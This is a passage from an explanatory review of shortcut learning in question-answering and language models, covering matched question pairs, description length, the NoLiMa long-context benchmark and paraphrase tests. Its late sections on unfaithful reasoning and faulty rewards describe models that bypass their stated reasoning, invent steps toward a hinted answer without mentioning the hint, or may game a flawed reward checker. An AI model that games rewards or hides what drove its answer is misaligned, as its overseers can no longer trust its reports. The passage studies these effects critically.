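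Guessing probably hides part of the drop. With the earlier correction for guessing, the estimated paraphrasing skill falls from 0.38 to 0.10 if passages have two candidate answers, and from about 0.54 to 0.33 if three. But the model trained on 90% shortcut versions had only a tenth as many challenging questions to learn from, which could account for some or all of the drop.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) also found that performance fell outside the training data, in a less controlled study of much larger models. They trained models on ExploreToM, a set of stories that test whether a reader can infer what the characters believe. Simple rules can answer many of its questions. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to between 94% and 96% on ExploreToM, depending on the training method, but fell from 43.6% to about 34–35% on a similar dataset,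 Hi-ToM.

A low score on Hi-ToM may only mean that the model learned a different dataset's shortcut, not that the shortcuts destroyed some reasoning ability. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, which gives the right answer 95% of the time.

### Training steps and hidden units

Both of the models Lai and colleagues tested did much better on the shortcut versions, even when trained on equal numbers of shortcut and challenging questions. The researchers suspected that the shortcuts were easier to learn. To test this, they trained BERT on only the shortcut versions or only the challenging ones and measured F1 on the training questions themselves. They used 1,000 pairs because BERT learned the full datasets within one or two passes, which left little time for a difference to appear.

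The results for QWM-Para were:

| | Shortcut versions | Challenging versions |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach an F1 of 0.90 | 250 | 350 |
| Unmasked hidden units needed for an F1 of 0.91 | 96 | 384 |

At the batch size of six listed for BERT, 250 steps is about one and a half passes through the 1,000 questions, and 350 steps is about two. The differences were in the same direction in SpM-Para.

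The second row comes from an experiment that kept the number of training steps fixed and masked some of the units in BERT's last layer, so that the part of the model that picks the answer couldn't use them. With 48 units, BERT could answer the shortcut version of the question about where Brazil's president lives. In the challenging version, it chose the Monumental Axis, another place in the passage, until it had all its units.

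The experiment measures how much of BERT's final output the answer predictor needs. Lai and colleagues describe it as a test of how many parameters each skill needs, which is too broad because the rest of BERT kept what it had learned in its original training. A small network trained from scratch might behave quite differently.

### The gap during training

In a third experiment, Lai and colleagues tracked the two test scores while models trained on mixtures with 10% or 90% shortcut versions. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and mixture, the shortcut score rose faster at first, which quickly opened a gap between the two scores. The gap then narrowed slightly in three of the four runs with 10% shortcut versions, but in only one of the four with 90%, and hardly changed in the rest.

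When BiDAF was trained on QWM-Para with 10% shortcut versions and 90% challenging ones, the F1 gap between the two peaked at 0.27 and narrowed only to 0.24 by the end, while F1 on challenging versions rose above 0.60. With 90% shortcut versions, F1 on shortcut versions stayed around 0.85, and F1 on challenging versions barely changed for 800 steps after its initial rise.

BERT also learned the shortcut version first on individual questions. When trained on SpM-Para with 10% shortcut versions, it could answer the shortcut version of "Why do these defections occur?" after 380 steps and the challenging version after 630.

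Their explanation is that gradient descent takes the easiest way to reduce the training loss, and once the trick works on most questions, the few that remain do little to make the model learn anything else. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the trick answers every shortcut version perfectly and leaves a fifty-fifty guess on every challenging one, where the loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If 10% of the training questions are shortcut versions, the average loss is still 0.62. If 90% are, it is only 0.07, so learning to paraphrase can lower it only slightly further.

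### Is the trick easier, or just the passage?

Passage length alone can't explain these results. The shortcut passage is usually shorter in QWM-Para but one sentence longer in SpM-Para, and BERT learned the shortcut versions faster in both. Length could still have affected the size of the difference, including the 250 and 350 steps from QWM-Para.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. In QWM-Para, deleting the rival answers makes question word matching possible, but it also helps a model that has partly learned the paraphrase. Such a model might give 1501 and 1506 similar probabilities in the challenging Luther passage and often choose the wrong one, a mistake it can't make in the shortcut passage because there is no other year to choose.

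An easy check would be to train BERT on the shortcut versions for 250 steps, then test it on the challenging versions of the same questions. If it picked rivals of the same type about as often as the correct answers, it would have learned only the type of the answer, whereas mostly correct answers would mean it had also been learning to paraphrase during those steps.

In SpM-Para, the shortcut passage contains the answer twice, and the training loss accepts either position. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all positions therefore starts with a loss that is ln 2 lower on the shortcut passage than on the challenging one. It also has two sentences from which to learn the answer. Adding a second paraphrase to the challenging passage would remove this advantage.

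The thresholds of 0.90 and 0.91 may also be too high. About a tenth of the challenging versions in the hand-checked sample were unanswerable, so BERT may have had to memorise answers to some unanswerable questions to reach those scores, which could account for some of the extra 100 steps. It would be fairer to compare the steps needed to reach a lower threshold, such as 0.70.

The experiments show that BERT fits the shortcut versions faster, and simple tricks are a plausible reason. But the experiments don't separate the effect of these tricks from everything else that makes those passages easier.

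### Which shortcut do models learn first?

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* compares shortcuts with one another instead of with paraphrasing. The researchers used fixed rules to sort questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions by whether each of three shortcuts works:

- **Position:** the answer is in the first sentence.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
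- **Type matching:** the answer is the only entity of its type in the passage.

The three shortcuts are position, word matching and type matching, and the last two are close to simple matching and question word matching. The researchers trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on questions that all three shortcuts can solve, then tested them on questions that only one can solve. In both datasets, both models did best on questions that only the position shortcut can solve. They also did better on questions that only word matching or only type matching can solve than on questions that no shortcut can solve, so they had learned a mixture of the three.

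This makes QWM-Para and SpM-Para harder to interpret, because position is a better cue in the shortcut versions of both. Some of the fast early learning Lai and colleagues saw may have come from position rather than the two tricks the datasets were built to study.

The shortcut a model learns first is not always the one it ends up using most. On two multiple-choice datasets, RACE and ReClor, models at first did better with a shortcut based on word overlap between an option and the rest of the text. By the end of training, they did better with one based on a single word that tends to occur in correct options, such as "and" in RACE. The researchers suggest that a model needs hundreds of steps to learn to recognize such a word, whereas its architecture may already make overlap easy to detect.

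### Measuring ease of learning in bits

The same paper measures how easy a shortcut is to learn by its *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. If a model can learn a pattern that predicts the answers, the message can be shorter.

In its original form, the measure has two parts, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) writes as

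$$L(D;M)=L(M)+L(D\mid M)$$

Here *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the number needed for the data once the receiver has the model. The first part is hard to calculate for a neural network. The shortcut study therefore uses an online code, which avoids sending the model:

1. Divide the questions into portions and send the first portion's answers without any help from a model.
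2. Train a new model on all the answers sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to send the next portion. An answer to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/8 costs three.
4. Repeat until all the answers have been sent, and add up the bits.

In symbols, the total is

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{S}\ \sum_{j\in B_k}\log_2 P_{k-1}(\text{answer}_j)$$

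where *S* is the number of portions, $B_k$ is the set of questions in portion *k*, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability that the model trained on all earlier portions gives to the correct answer. For the first portion, $P_0$ gives every possible answer the same probability. A model that learns quickly makes good predictions early and produces a small total.

The researchers calculated this for sets of questions on which only one shortcut works. The results, in thousands of bits, were:

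| Working shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Averaged over the 1,400 questions in each SQuAD set, BERT needed about 3.3 bits per answer with the position shortcut and 4.1 with type matching. The Natural Questions sets had 4,000 questions each, so their totals can't be compared with the SQuAD totals.

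Position is clearly the easiest shortcut to learn in Natural Questions. The evidence for this is weaker in SQuAD. Word matching had the shortest description length for RoBERTa, and for BERT the difference between position and word matching was only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

A bigger problem is that each row uses different questions. Questions whose answer is in the first sentence may be easier for some other reason. Matched pairs were meant to avoid this problem with sorting questions. A natural next step would be to apply the online code to both versions of the same source items. This would cover the whole course of learning instead of one threshold, and memorising answers to broken questions wouldn't improve a model's predictions, because each model predicts answers to questions it hasn't trained on.

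### How many counterexamples does it take?

In the shortcut study, BERT's gap for position closed when 70% of the training questions were counterexamples, on which the shortcut fails. This method didn't work for word matching or type matching. In RACE, the gap closed at 80% counterexamples for the single-word shortcut and 90% for overlap.

The researchers conclude that a shortcut that is easier to learn needs a smaller share of counterexamples. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had found almost the opposite in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, where shortcuts that were easier to extract from the model's internal representations needed more counterexamples in grammatical tasks. They argue that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can be extracted and on the evidence in the training data. They measured success by low error on the counterexamples, not by equal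 scores on the two groups, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Another reason to be cautious about the 70%, 80% and 90% shares is that a cue stops being useful when it is right no more often than chance. In a passage with five equally likely answer sentences, the first is wrong 80% of the time. With four answer options, a cue that picks one at random is wrong 75% of the time. The gaps all closed at shares fairly near these rates, so the shares may reflect when each cue stops carrying information more than how easily a model learns it.

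Type matching never reaches such a point. Even if a passage contains five people, the answer to a "who" question is still one of them. Knowing the type narrows the choice whatever the share of shortcut questions in training, and questions with one candidate remain easier for any model that sometimes guesses. A persistent gap is therefore weak evidence that the model can't give up the shortcut. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the gap on QWM-Para stayed wide even without shortcut versions in training. It closed only on QWM/subs-Para, the variant that randomises entity types.

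The two papers can both be right, although their advice seems to differ. Lai and colleagues say that a larger share of challenging questions encourages models to learn the harder skill. The later paper reports that changing the proportions isn't enough for word and type matching, which are essentially the shortcuts Lai and colleagues studied. The first claim is about the score on challenging questions, and the second is about the gap between that score and the score on shortcut questions. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, a larger share of challenging questions raised the score on those questions without removing the gap.

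### When does a harder rule become worth learning?

Description length may also explain why the amount of data matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total description length, *L* + *ND*, where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* is the number of training examples and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's errors. A simple trick has a small *L* but a larger *D*, so the learner chooses it when data are scarce and switches to a longer, more accurate rule once there are enough examples for the reduction in *ND* to outweigh the extra length.

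Applied to matched pairs, this gives a surprisingly specific prediction. Let *q* be the share of shortcut versions, and suppose the trick costs δ extra bits on each challenging version and none on shortcut versions. Paraphrasing then becomes the cheaper rule when

$$N(1-q)>\frac{L_{\text{paraphrasing}}-L_{\text{trick}}}{\delta}$$

The left side counts only the challenging questions, so on this account BiDAF should be as likely to learn paraphrasing from 631 challenging questions alone as from the same 631 mixed with 5,675 shortcut versions. If the shortcut versions made things worse, the cause would have to be how gradient descent searches for a rule, as Lai and colleagues suspected.

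So far, support for the compression theory comes from images. Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits whose colour gave an unreliable clue to the label, and report that networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data isn't always safer, because with enough examples a network may benefit from learning a complicated clue that works only in the training data, such as a set of watermarks.

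Something like this threshold also appears in language models. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus sentences that compare two entities, for example by stating which of two countries is larger. They tracked which features best predicted each model's choices. The best predictor was at first how often each country appeared in the training text, then whether a country came first or last in the question, and only later its actual area.

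Every run used the same total amount of text. When comparison sentences made up 0.01% of it, the models never stopped relying on position. At 0.1%, they learned the correct rule after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% they learned it within 1,000 steps without first relying on position. As in Lai and colleagues' mixtures, the share and the number of useful examples changed together, so we can't tell from this result which of them matters.

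Chan and colleagues also followed OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, word frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong. This is hard to explain as the model finding an easy way to answer the question. The preference for frequent names seems to come from ordinary text, before the model has learned much about the task, so an early shortcut need not be one that the task has rewarded.

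### Shortcuts in synthetic arithmetic

Arithmetic lets researchers calculate exactly how useful a shortcut is. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on two million chains such as

$$a\times b-c\ \rightarrow\ d-c\ \rightarrow\ o$$

where *d* is the product of *a* and *b*, and *o* is the answer. They did all calculations modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. They also replaced some numbers at random. In one experiment, 1% of the opening expressions and 10% of the intermediate steps contained such an error.

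The model first learned to calculate the answer from the intermediate step. This takes one operation, but the errors limited its accuracy to about 90%. Later it learned to ignore that step and calculate the answer from the opening expression, which takes two operations and gave about 99% accuracy. In this case, the shortcut that bypasses the written reasoning was more complex than the rule that follows it.

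The researchers then deliberately added a shortcut by changing the chains to $(a\pm b)\times c\rightarrow d\times c\rightarrow o$, modulo 38. They treated a question as having a shortcut if *c* was 0, 2 or 19, reasoning that the answer is then often zero. To see whether the model used the intermediate step, they replaced *d* with a random number and checked whether the answer changed. They report that the model relied less on that step when a shortcut was available.

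Their evidence for this is much weaker than it looks, because one of the three supposed shortcuts hardly works. For a random *d*, the chance that the answer is zero is the greatest common divisor of *c* and 38, divided by 38. That is 100% when *c* is 0 and 50% when *c* is 19, but only about 5% when *c* is 2, the same as for most other even numbers.

More seriously, the same formula gives the chance that replacing *d* leaves the correct answer unchanged. If *c* is 0, for instance, the answer is zero whatever *d* is. A model that followed every step correctly would therefore keep its answer about 52% of the time on the shortcut questions and 8% of the time on the full set. It would seem to use its reasoning less often when a shortcut was available, even though it always used it. The paper's other two measures have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues could correct for it by comparing each result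 with the result from a perfect step-by-step calculator.

The paper's main text is also inconsistent with its appendix. The main text reports a lower rate of unchanged answers on shortcut questions, which by the paper's definition would mean more use of the intermediate step, but the two measures in the appendix indicate less use. The result about the order of learning doesn't depend on any of this.

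### Cues that trigger the wrong tool

A shortcut can also affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looks like the name of a web index, to all the questions of one kind.

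The model answered matched pairs of questions, identical except that one had the cue and the other didn't. The effect of the cue is the difference in how often the model used the tool. After training with the web-index label on factual questions, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems from DeepMath, the difference was 19.9 points. For a model trained without cues, adding the label made a difference of less than two points on either set.

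The question is the same in both versions, so this is cleaner evidence than a comparison between two passages. An unnecessary search can also leave the answer unchanged, so accuracy alone may miss the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it. Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue went with search during training:

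| Share of cued training questions paired with search | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%, although a cue that is right 70% of the time still carries information. This looks more like a threshold than like the gradual decline in BiDAF's scores. But each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps, and the drop could occur elsewhere in other runs.

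Adding code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems had little effect. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath hardly changed. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only when it has learned to use that tool well.

This seems to reverse the order that Lai and colleagues found, where models learned the shortcut before the skill, but the two shortcuts work differently. Matching question words replaces paraphrasing, whereas the web-index label only indicates when to use a skill. A model can't earn rewards by searching when it sees the right cue until searching helps it answer.

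The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put the code cues on factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, extra searches rose by at most 3.5 points. They didn't vary competence independently of the task, so some other difference between factual questions and mathematics may explain the result. Training the model for longer, until it also improved at mathematics, would be a more direct test.

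Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that GPT-5 Nano judged unnecessary. The extra searches on mathematics problems fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 points, and accuracy did not decline. Their results with this penalty cover only mathematics, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so they do not show whether the model would still search when a factual question required it.

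## What do paired tests show about large language models?

In long texts, large language models find a fact more easily when the question repeats the fact's wording. The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 benchmark NoLiMa, where one model correctly answered 98.5% of such questions but only 56.2% of those that required an association. Some newer models seem to have largely overcome this problem. Researchers have also reworded exam questions and removed hints from prompts, but those results are harder to interpret because a model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

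All these tests use models that have already been trained. Researchers seldom control a large language model's training data, so instead of varying it, they compare the model's answers to two versions of a question.

### One fact, asked for in different ways

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert a short fact (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask about it. Many such questions repeat the needle's words, so simple matching is enough to find it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, wrote questions that share almost no words with the needle. One of their needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." They asked for Yuki's name in three ways:

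| Type of question | What it asks | Outside knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who lives next to the Semper Opera House | None |
| One-hop | "Which character has been to Dresden?" | The opera house is in Dresden |
| Two-hop | Who has been to the state of Saxony | The opera house is in Dresden, and Dresden is in Saxony |

The direct question is the shortcut version and the one-hop question is the challenging version. Only the question changes, so the passage is the same length in both versions, unlike in QWM-Para and SpM-Para.

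The benchmark has 58 combinations of a needle with a one-hop or two-hop question. Modarressi and colleagues tested each one with the needle at 26 evenly spaced positions in each of five haystacks, which gives 7,540 tests at every text length. They made the haystacks from random snippets of ten openly licensed books, so a model couldn't rely on having memorised a whole book.

### Filtering the haystack

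A book might mention Dresden, or describe another character who has been there. The first would add a misleading word match and the second a rival answer, so Modarressi and colleagues filtered the books in two steps:

1. They used Contriever, a model that represents similar words by similar lists of numbers, to find the 20 words in the books closest to each question's keyword. One of the researchers flagged those that were too close, and they deleted every sentence containing a flagged word.
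2. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, read the remaining text in overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters and looked for anything that could answer one of the questions. A researcher reviewed what it found and decided what to remove. They repeated this until there was nothing left to delete.

To check the second step, they hid each needle in 100 random chunks, and Llama gave the right result 99.8% of the time. But a planted needle is probably easier to detect than a subtle hint in a novel. If Llama missed a hint that a stronger model detected, the stronger model could lose marks for a defensible answer.

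The NoLiMa paper measures word overlap with ROUGE-1 precision, the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text, or needle. This resembles Lai and colleagues' overlap rate, except that ROUGE-1 normally includes stop words. The score was 0.905 for the original needle-in-a-haystack test and 0.069 for NoLiMa, which means that a six-word NoLiMa question would share less than half a word with its needle on average. The paper also reports 0.966 for ∞Bench, a set of questions about long documents, but that figure is less informative because it compares each question with the whole document, and a book contains most common words.

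### The gap opens as the text gets longer

Modarressi and colleagues report these scores for Llama 3.3 70B, as percentages of correct answers:

| Question | 1K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-hop | 97.1 | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-hop, with four names to choose from | – | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two-hop | 90.6 | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two-hop, with four names to choose from | – | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

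At 32K tokens, the gap between direct and one-hop questions is 42.3 percentage points. If that were the only result, Llama might simply not know where the opera house is. But missing knowledge would lower the one-hop score at every length, and at 1K tokens the score is 97.1%. Even if Llama had answered every direct question correctly at that length, the gap there would have been only 2.9 points. So at least

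$$(98.5-56.2)-(100-97.1)=39.4$$

points of the gap opened as the text got longer.

Length alone can't explain the gap either, because the direct score hardly changes between 8K and 32K. Llama can evidently find a sentence in a long text when the question repeats the sentence's words. The difficulty comes from combining a long text with a question that is worded differently.

For two-hop questions, the length of the whole text matters more than the needle's distance from the question. In a separate test, Modarressi and colleagues put needles only in the last 2,000 tokens, so that they were equally far from the question in short and long texts. Llama still did worse on two-hop questions when the whole text was longer. The researchers attribute this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to decide which earlier words matter for the one it is processing. In their explanation, a longer text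 spreads attention over more words, and without a repeated word the model has trouble picking out the right sentence. This fits the results, but they didn't test it by looking inside the model.

Models did better when "Yuki" came before "Semper Opera House" than after it. The paper offers a similar explanation for this effect of word order. These models process text from left to right, so what they compute at "Semper Opera House" can include Yuki's name only if the name came first.

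The pattern was similar across the 13 models in the main test, 11 of which scored less than half of their base score at 32K tokens. The base score summarises a model's performance on texts of up to 1K tokens. GPT-4o, the best of the 13, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The base score is slightly too high because it takes each question's best result from three short lengths, but this could account for only a small part of the drops.

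### Adding helpful and unhelpful word matches

The rows with four names come from a multiple-choice test, in which Modarressi and colleagues left the question unchanged but listed the right name and three names from the haystack. At 32K tokens, this raised Llama's one-hop score from 56.2% to 93.1%. Guessing accounts for little of the increase, since the earlier correction, applied to four options, implies that Llama could answer about 91% of the questions without guessing.

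The most likely explanation is that Llama can search for each name, find the sentence about Yuki and then connect the opera house with Dresden. If so, it can still make the association in a long text, and its main difficulty is finding the sentence. But the list may introduce a shortcut. Yuki appears once, in a sentence unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas a character from one of the books may appear many times. A model could pick the name that stands out without connecting the opera house with Dresden. Listing names from other planted sentences would rule this out.

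In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence that repeats the question's keyword, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper." The longest tested text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score fell from 8K tokens to 1K. The added sentence also hurt performance on short texts, lowering base scores from 99.3% to 93.8% for GPT-4o and from 97.3% to 84.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

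The sentence about the newspaper doesn't name anyone, so it doesn't point to a wrong answer, and this version isn't quite a misleading one. A sentence such as "Lisa read an article about Dresden" would be a stronger test, because the researchers could count how often the model answers "Lisa".

### Association is broader than paraphrase

NoLiMa doesn't measure paraphrasing skill as such, because its questions require inference. A reader needs only English to see that "received his master's degree" is close in meaning to "graduated". But to get from "lives next to the Semper Opera House" to "has been to Dresden", the reader has to know where the opera house is and infer that people have been to the place where they live. Another of Modarressi and colleagues' needles, about a character who "has been vegan for years", is a little closer to paraphrase when the question asks who can't eat fish-based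 meals, but it still requires an inference.

A model might do badly on NoLiMa and still recognise ordinary paraphrases in long texts. A test could use a needle such as "Yuki received her master's degree in 1506" and ask either who received a master's degree or who graduated. If the accuracy gap between the two questions still grew with text length, the associations that NoLiMa requires couldn't be the reason.

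### Where newer models stand

Modarressi and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, which scored 79.8% at 32K tokens and 64.7% at 128K, compared with a base score of 97.0%. Its scores were better than GPT-4o's at both lengths, but the drop was still large for a model that accepts a million tokens.

Letting models reason before they answer reduces the drop in accuracy on long inputs, but didn't eliminate it in the models tested. With up to three sentences of reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's score at 32K tokens rose from 56.2% to 60.6% on one-hop questions and from 25.9% to 34.3% on two-hop questions. On the ten hardest combinations of needle and question, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 31.1% at 32K tokens, down from a base score of 99.9%. The researchers capped reasoning models' output at 1,536 tokens, including the answer, which may have cut some reasoning short.

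Some newer models do far better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa for texts of 10,000 to a million characters, the longest of which have very roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. In one test they hid two facts, for example that Stuart is vegan and that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. They asked who can't eat brandade and had the model cite the lines that supported its answer. These are the percentages of cases in which models cited each fact:

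| Model | Fact about the person | Fact about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 29.4 |

The fact about the person doesn't mention brandade, so it is the better test of search without word matching. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 almost always found it. The fact about the food repeats the question's key word, so it should be easier to find, yet GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom cited it. They may have found it but not cited it, because a model trained on text that explains brandade can answer without that line.

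We can't tell from these results how large the NoLiMa gap is for newer models, because Banerjee and colleagues didn't ask direct questions for comparison and used only needles about diet, with two characters and 16 combinations of needle and position at each length. They also found that asking for citations often improved the answers themselves. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, it raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points. A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on the instructions.

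Small models still struggle with NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, scored 30.6% at 4K tokens and 4.0% at 32K. On another question-answering task, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The contrast suggests that the lack of matching words matters, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. Qwen's NoLiMa score was already low at 4K, so some of its failures may come from missing knowledge, an explanation that Llama's high score on short texts ruled out for Llama.

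Direct questions are an important control because models also do worse on longer texts in other tests. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells search software for AI applications, found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of up to a million tokens. On a retrieval task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 85.0 out of 100 across lengths up to 128K tokens and 49.7 across lengths up to a million. Neither study isolates word matching. If a newer model did worse on NoLiMa at a million tokens, we'd need its score on direct questions to know whether the different wording caused the drop.

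More capable models have come out since these tests and may do better still. The most useful next experiment would be to test them on NoLiMa's direct and one-hop questions, at context lengths where the direct questions remain easy.

### Rewording exam questions

Researchers can also take an ordinary exam question and change only its wording. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, did this with 599 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a collection of school science questions with an easy and a challenging part. Two models with about seven billion parameters took turns, one rewording the questions and the other answering them. The answer options stayed exactly the same. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons:

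| Model answering | Part of ARC | Questions | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 300 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 299 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 300 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 299 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

(The second drop is presumably 0.07 because Navarro Carranza rounded after subtracting.)

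The true drop could be larger or smaller than the one measured. The program checked that each paraphrase wasn't empty, differed from the original and wasn't much shorter, but it didn't check that the meaning stayed the same. Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases had added or lost information, which may have made the drop look larger. When a paraphrase kept failing the checks, the program used the original question instead. The models answered without randomness, so they gave the same answer to these questions both times, which made the drop look smaller. If a fifth of the questions kept their original wording, for example, an overall drop of 0.06 would mean a drop of 0.075 on the reworded ones.

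Rewording also turned some wrong answers into right ones, though less often than the reverse. Navarro Carranza doesn't give the counts, which we'd need for McNemar's test. A drop of 0.06 on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 right answers. If the model lost 30 and gained 12, the test statistic is 17²/42 = 6.9, above the 3.84 needed for significance. If it lost 60 and gained 42, the statistic is only 17²/102 = 2.8. Chance is a less likely explanation because all four comparisons went the same way, but they aren't independent, since both models answered the same questions.

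### Sensitivity to wording is not the same as using a shortcut

The ARC drop doesn't measure shortcut use, because the paraphrases weren't designed to remove any particular shortcut. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised the original questions or learned superficial patterns in their wording. Those are reasonable guesses, but a model could also fail because a paraphrase is clumsy, or because the model only slightly favoured its original answer and any small change would have changed that answer.

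A model can also give consistent answers to paraphrased questions without understanding them. Suppose a passage contains only one date, 1506, and a model uses nothing but question word matching. It will answer "1506" to "When did Luther graduate?", "When did Luther complete his degree?" and "When did Luther finish university?", because all three contain "when". It would therefore get a perfect robustness score on a paraphrase test with these questions.

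To link a drop in accuracy to a shortcut, researchers have to change the suspected cue separately from the rest of the wording. For ARC, they could add a control paraphrase that keeps the words each question shares with the correct option. If accuracy fell only when a paraphrase removed those words, word matching would be a much better explanation than general sensitivity to rewording. To test for memorisation, they could reword questions written after the models' training and see whether the drop is smaller.

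### Adding and removing a hint

A hint makes it easy to name the cue, because the researcher writes it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied three small models, each with three or four billion parameters, on mathematics and programming questions. They gave the models a shortcut in three ways:

- **A stated hint.** The prompt begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer.
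- **A hidden hint.** In mathematics, the correct answer appears as the question's index number. The models first went through reinforcement learning on such questions, so they could discover the pattern.
- **A faulty reward.** During training, the program that checks answers also accepts any number divisible by 5 in mathematics, or any solution that contains a "2" in programming.

For each of the two kinds of hint, the model gets the same question with and without the hint. If it answers correctly only with the hint, the paper calls that answer *shortcut reasoning*. The hinted prompt is then the shortcut version, and the plain prompt is the challenging one.

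In one of the paper's examples, a model has to work out how many mascots a girl owns. With the hint, it gives the correct answer, 60, but on the way it accepts 17/6 as approximately equal to 3/7, and it never mentions the professor. This looks very much like a model inventing steps to reach an answer it already had. But the output printed as its answer without the hint is about the area of some rugs, so the example doesn't show that the model fails the mascot problem on its own.

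Another example shows that the label isn't always a good description of what the model did. The question asks how many of 93 pupils take only a mathematics class. Without the hidden hint, the model correctly works out that the answer is 39, but then switches to 28 because it would fit "typical" answer options better. Zhang and colleagues say that the model has lost its ability to reason and imagined a hint, but it had solved the problem before it abandoned the answer. With the hint, it gives a similar derivation and stays with 39. The hint may have changed the model's final answer without replacing the calculation.

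Testing with the faulty reward requires only one answer per question. Zhang and colleagues call an answer shortcut reasoning if the faulty checker accepts it and the correct checker rejects it. This label has a different weakness, because an ordinary mistake can happen to be divisible by 5. In their example, the correct answer is 16, and the model finds the right two terms, 1 and 15, but answers 15. It may have given 15 to get the reward or forgotten to add the terms.

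### One answer to each version is not enough

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. This affects the label for hints. Let $p_h$ be the probability that a model is right with the hint and $p_0$ the probability that it is right without it. If each version gets one independent answer, the chance of the label "shortcut reasoning" is

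$$p_h(1-p_0)$$

Four invented questions show how misleading this can be:

| Question | $p_h$ | $p_0$ | Chance of the label | Real effect of the hint, $p_h-p_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
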